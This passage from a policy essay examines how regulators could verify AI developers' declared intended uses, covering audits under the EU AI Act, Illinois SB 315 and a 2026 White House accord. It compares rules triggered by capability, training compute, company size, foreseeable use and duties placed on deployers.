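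Companies will also learn what the screen looks for. If they remove it from their websites and the screen catches only 30% of false claims, the authority will see 75 flags instead of 105, which could look like better compliance. A random sample of 100 would then contain seven or eight false claims on average instead of four or five. That increase would be a warning sign, but chance could produce a difference that large in one year's sample, so the authority should repeat the sampling and combine the results.

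The programme covers only providers that registered an exemption. To find providers that never accepted their product was on the list, the authority would have to search the market, for example by collecting adverts aimed at recruiters or asking large employers which products they use.

### Who may audit at the end of 2026

The EU's market surveillance authorities have the clearest mandate to check intended use, because they have to decide whether a provider has classified its system correctly. They can demand documents, and under EU product-safety law they can buy products under a cover identity. The AI Act lets them do this remotely, which suits software sold by online subscription. But the high-risk duties for recruitment don't apply until December 2027, so for now the authorities have few classifications to enforce.

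They also have little guidance on method. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, finds that the Act gives few details on where in a system audits should take place, who should be involved and what they should evaluate.

The Commission's AI Office can check intended use for systems that a company builds on its own model, but its visible work so far concerns safety. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, such as those about computing power and test results.

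Illinois will require annual outside audits of large AI developers from January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law-firm note, calls this a move from self-reported compliance to verification. The law covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit. Before releasing a model, every covered developer must publish the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use.

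It isn't clear whether the auditor will have to check that the published uses are true. Latham & Watkins and Cooley both say that the audit covers substantial compliance with the law, which includes the duty to publish intended uses. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audits more narrowly as "independent third-party safety audits". An auditor who only confirms that the developer published a list of uses could approve "general assistance with writing, research and analysis" without asking how many customers use the model to rank job applicants. The company that makes the CV tool won't face an audit, because it is too small and didn't train the model.

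The rules on who may be an auditor became stricter as the bill progressed. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes a legislator, Curran, who saw nothing in the bill to stop "my next-door neighbor" from doing the job. According to Latham & Watkins, the final law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. Auditors must have access to all materials they reasonably need, though the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises without taking notes.

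The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat. A representative of the industry group TechNet raised a different objection in the CNHI article, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That objection applies even more to intended use than to safety procedures, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a plan for reporting incidents by reading it, but has to interpret a phrase such as "general assistance".

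The White House accord of September 2026 will produce outside audits sooner, but they aren't about intended use. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No date has been set for finishing the work. The auditor will assess whether the companies' internal controls work against risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company could therefore pass the audit even if its description of what its assistant is for is misleading.

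Nobody can force the companies to keep the agreement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the government announced no enforcement mechanism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what counts as independence, so one company could hire a demanding auditor and another a firm that helped design its controls. This gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter standards.

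### Rules based on what a model can do

Lawmakers could avoid many disputes about intended use by basing the rules on something else, such as a model's abilities. If a model could give expert help with making a biological weapon, its developer would have to add safeguards, whatever use the developer had declared. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work roughly like this.

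If the rules depended on a model's abilities instead of its declared use, a developer could no longer reduce its duties by writing a vague or narrow description. Customers who found new uses for the model wouldn't make its classification wrong either. But the developer usually measures those abilities itself, and it chooses the questions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. A model that solves a hard task 20% of the time on one attempt will solve it at least once in five attempts 67% of the time, if the attempts are independent. If the rules apply above 50%, the developer can decide whether they cover its model by choosing how to test it. The classification can also become outdated, because a model may gain abilities after the test when a customer retrains it or connects it to new software.

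*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a different criticism, that these thresholds set requirements for developers but barely address who may obtain a dangerous ability. A vaccine laboratory and an anonymous customer present different risks even if they use the same model. To treat them differently, the developer has to ask what they want the model for, and the answer is another declaration of intended use, this time from the customer.

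Ability is also a poor trigger for ordinary uses such as hiring, because nearly every language model can rank CVs. Ability works best as a trigger when few models have it and few customers need it.

### Rules based on computing power

The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to quantify than its intended use. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois start at 10²⁶. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured.

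*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends computing thresholds because they place little burden on the industry, since only a few companies can train the largest models, and only once or twice a year. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts critics' point that computing can be a poor proxy for risk, but argues that it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate AI systems well. It considers the objection weaker when the rule only requires registration, because registering a harmless model is a small burden. This is sensible, since a crude threshold would do much more damage if it led to harmless models being banned.

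The developer still supplies the compute figure. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold. Illinois also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so if these added another 20%, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply. An outsider who doesn't know the amount of later training can't tell whether the law covers the developer.

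*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every training run. Developers can also stay below a threshold by splitting up training or by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers). Reports from cloud companies could help, much as employers' reports help tax authorities. The paper describes such reporting as feasible, but nobody has tested how well it works against a developer trying to cheat. It also wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres.

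Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. The same paper estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months.

Even accurate computing figures wouldn't help a rejected job applicant, because a small model that runs on a laptop can sort CVs. A computing threshold would therefore leave most hiring software outside the rules, and it would remove errors about intended use in hiring only by excluding that software.

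### Rules based on the developer's size

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators should focus on companies rather than models. Developers update their models constantly, and new training methods soon make a definition of "frontier model" out of date, but the company remains the same. A regulator could examine how a large developer manages all its products without having to classify each one.

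Revenue is also much harder to misstate than intended use, because accountants, tax authorities and investors already check it. A company that understates its revenue to avoid AI rules may have to explain itself to all three. The Illinois law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so it is harder for a company to avoid the law by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

A company's size has little to do with what a particular product does. A rule based only on size would cover a large company's tool for tidying up meeting notes and miss a start-up's tool for rejecting job applicants, although start-ups have the strongest financial reason to under-declare. Low revenue also does not mean that a model is weak, because a new laboratory can spend billions of investors' money before it sells anything. A threshold based on research spending would catch such a laboratory, but accountants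 would have to decide which costs count as AI research.

### Rules based on foreseeable use

Under a rule based on foreseeable use, the maker of the office assistant would be responsible for its use in recruitment if the maker should have expected customers to upload CVs. Developers would no longer benefit from vague descriptions. A sincere belief that nobody would use the product for hiring wouldn't excuse the maker if that belief was unreasonable.

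Under such a rule, authorities would judge what the developer should have known instead of what it said, which is also hard to do consistently. Once an authority has found 2,000 recruiters using the assistant, recruitment will seem like an obvious use, even if it wasn't when the product went on sale. Auditors could reduce this hindsight bias by asking a panel to list the likely uses from the original product description, without telling the panel what customers later did.

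A rule could instead depend on how a model is actually used. For example, it could apply once more than a certain number of business customers use the model to rank applicants. This would be more precise, but it would reward developers for not analysing their traffic unless the law also required that analysis. A developer that publishes its model's weights can foresee almost every use but observe almost none, so its obligations would be extensive or minimal depending on whether the rule counted foreseeable or observed uses.

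### Duties on the deployer

An employer knows it is ranking applicants, so a rule addressed to employers doesn't depend on a software company's prediction of how its tool will be used. If the employer starts using an old tool in a new way, its duties can change the same day. Mukundan and colleagues propose a strict version of such a rule, called a "Validity Case". An institution that relies on an AI system's claim about a person would have to state the claim, support it with evidence and set out the limits of its use. If the evidence failed, the institution might have to narrow the use, drop the claim or reconsider past decisions. An independent reviewer would check the case.

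The AI Act already requires some deployers, from December 2027, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and to report the results to the market surveillance authority. According to Uuk, the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment until 15 January 2027. The duty mostly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring and some kinds of insurance, so most private employers don't have to do the assessment. It also applies only to high-risk systems, so a deployer may rely on the provider's classification to decide whether it has a duty.

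A deployer that has to decide for itself can make the same errors as a developer. Most of the New York employers that answered researchers' emails said the city's hiring law didn't apply to them, and outsiders couldn't check this. Deployers are also less able to test a system, because they didn't build it and may not know how its maker trained it. There are also far more deployers than developers, so an authority that could audit a few hundred software companies would have to choose which of many thousands of employers to audit, some of which might paste CVs into an office assistant only once a year.
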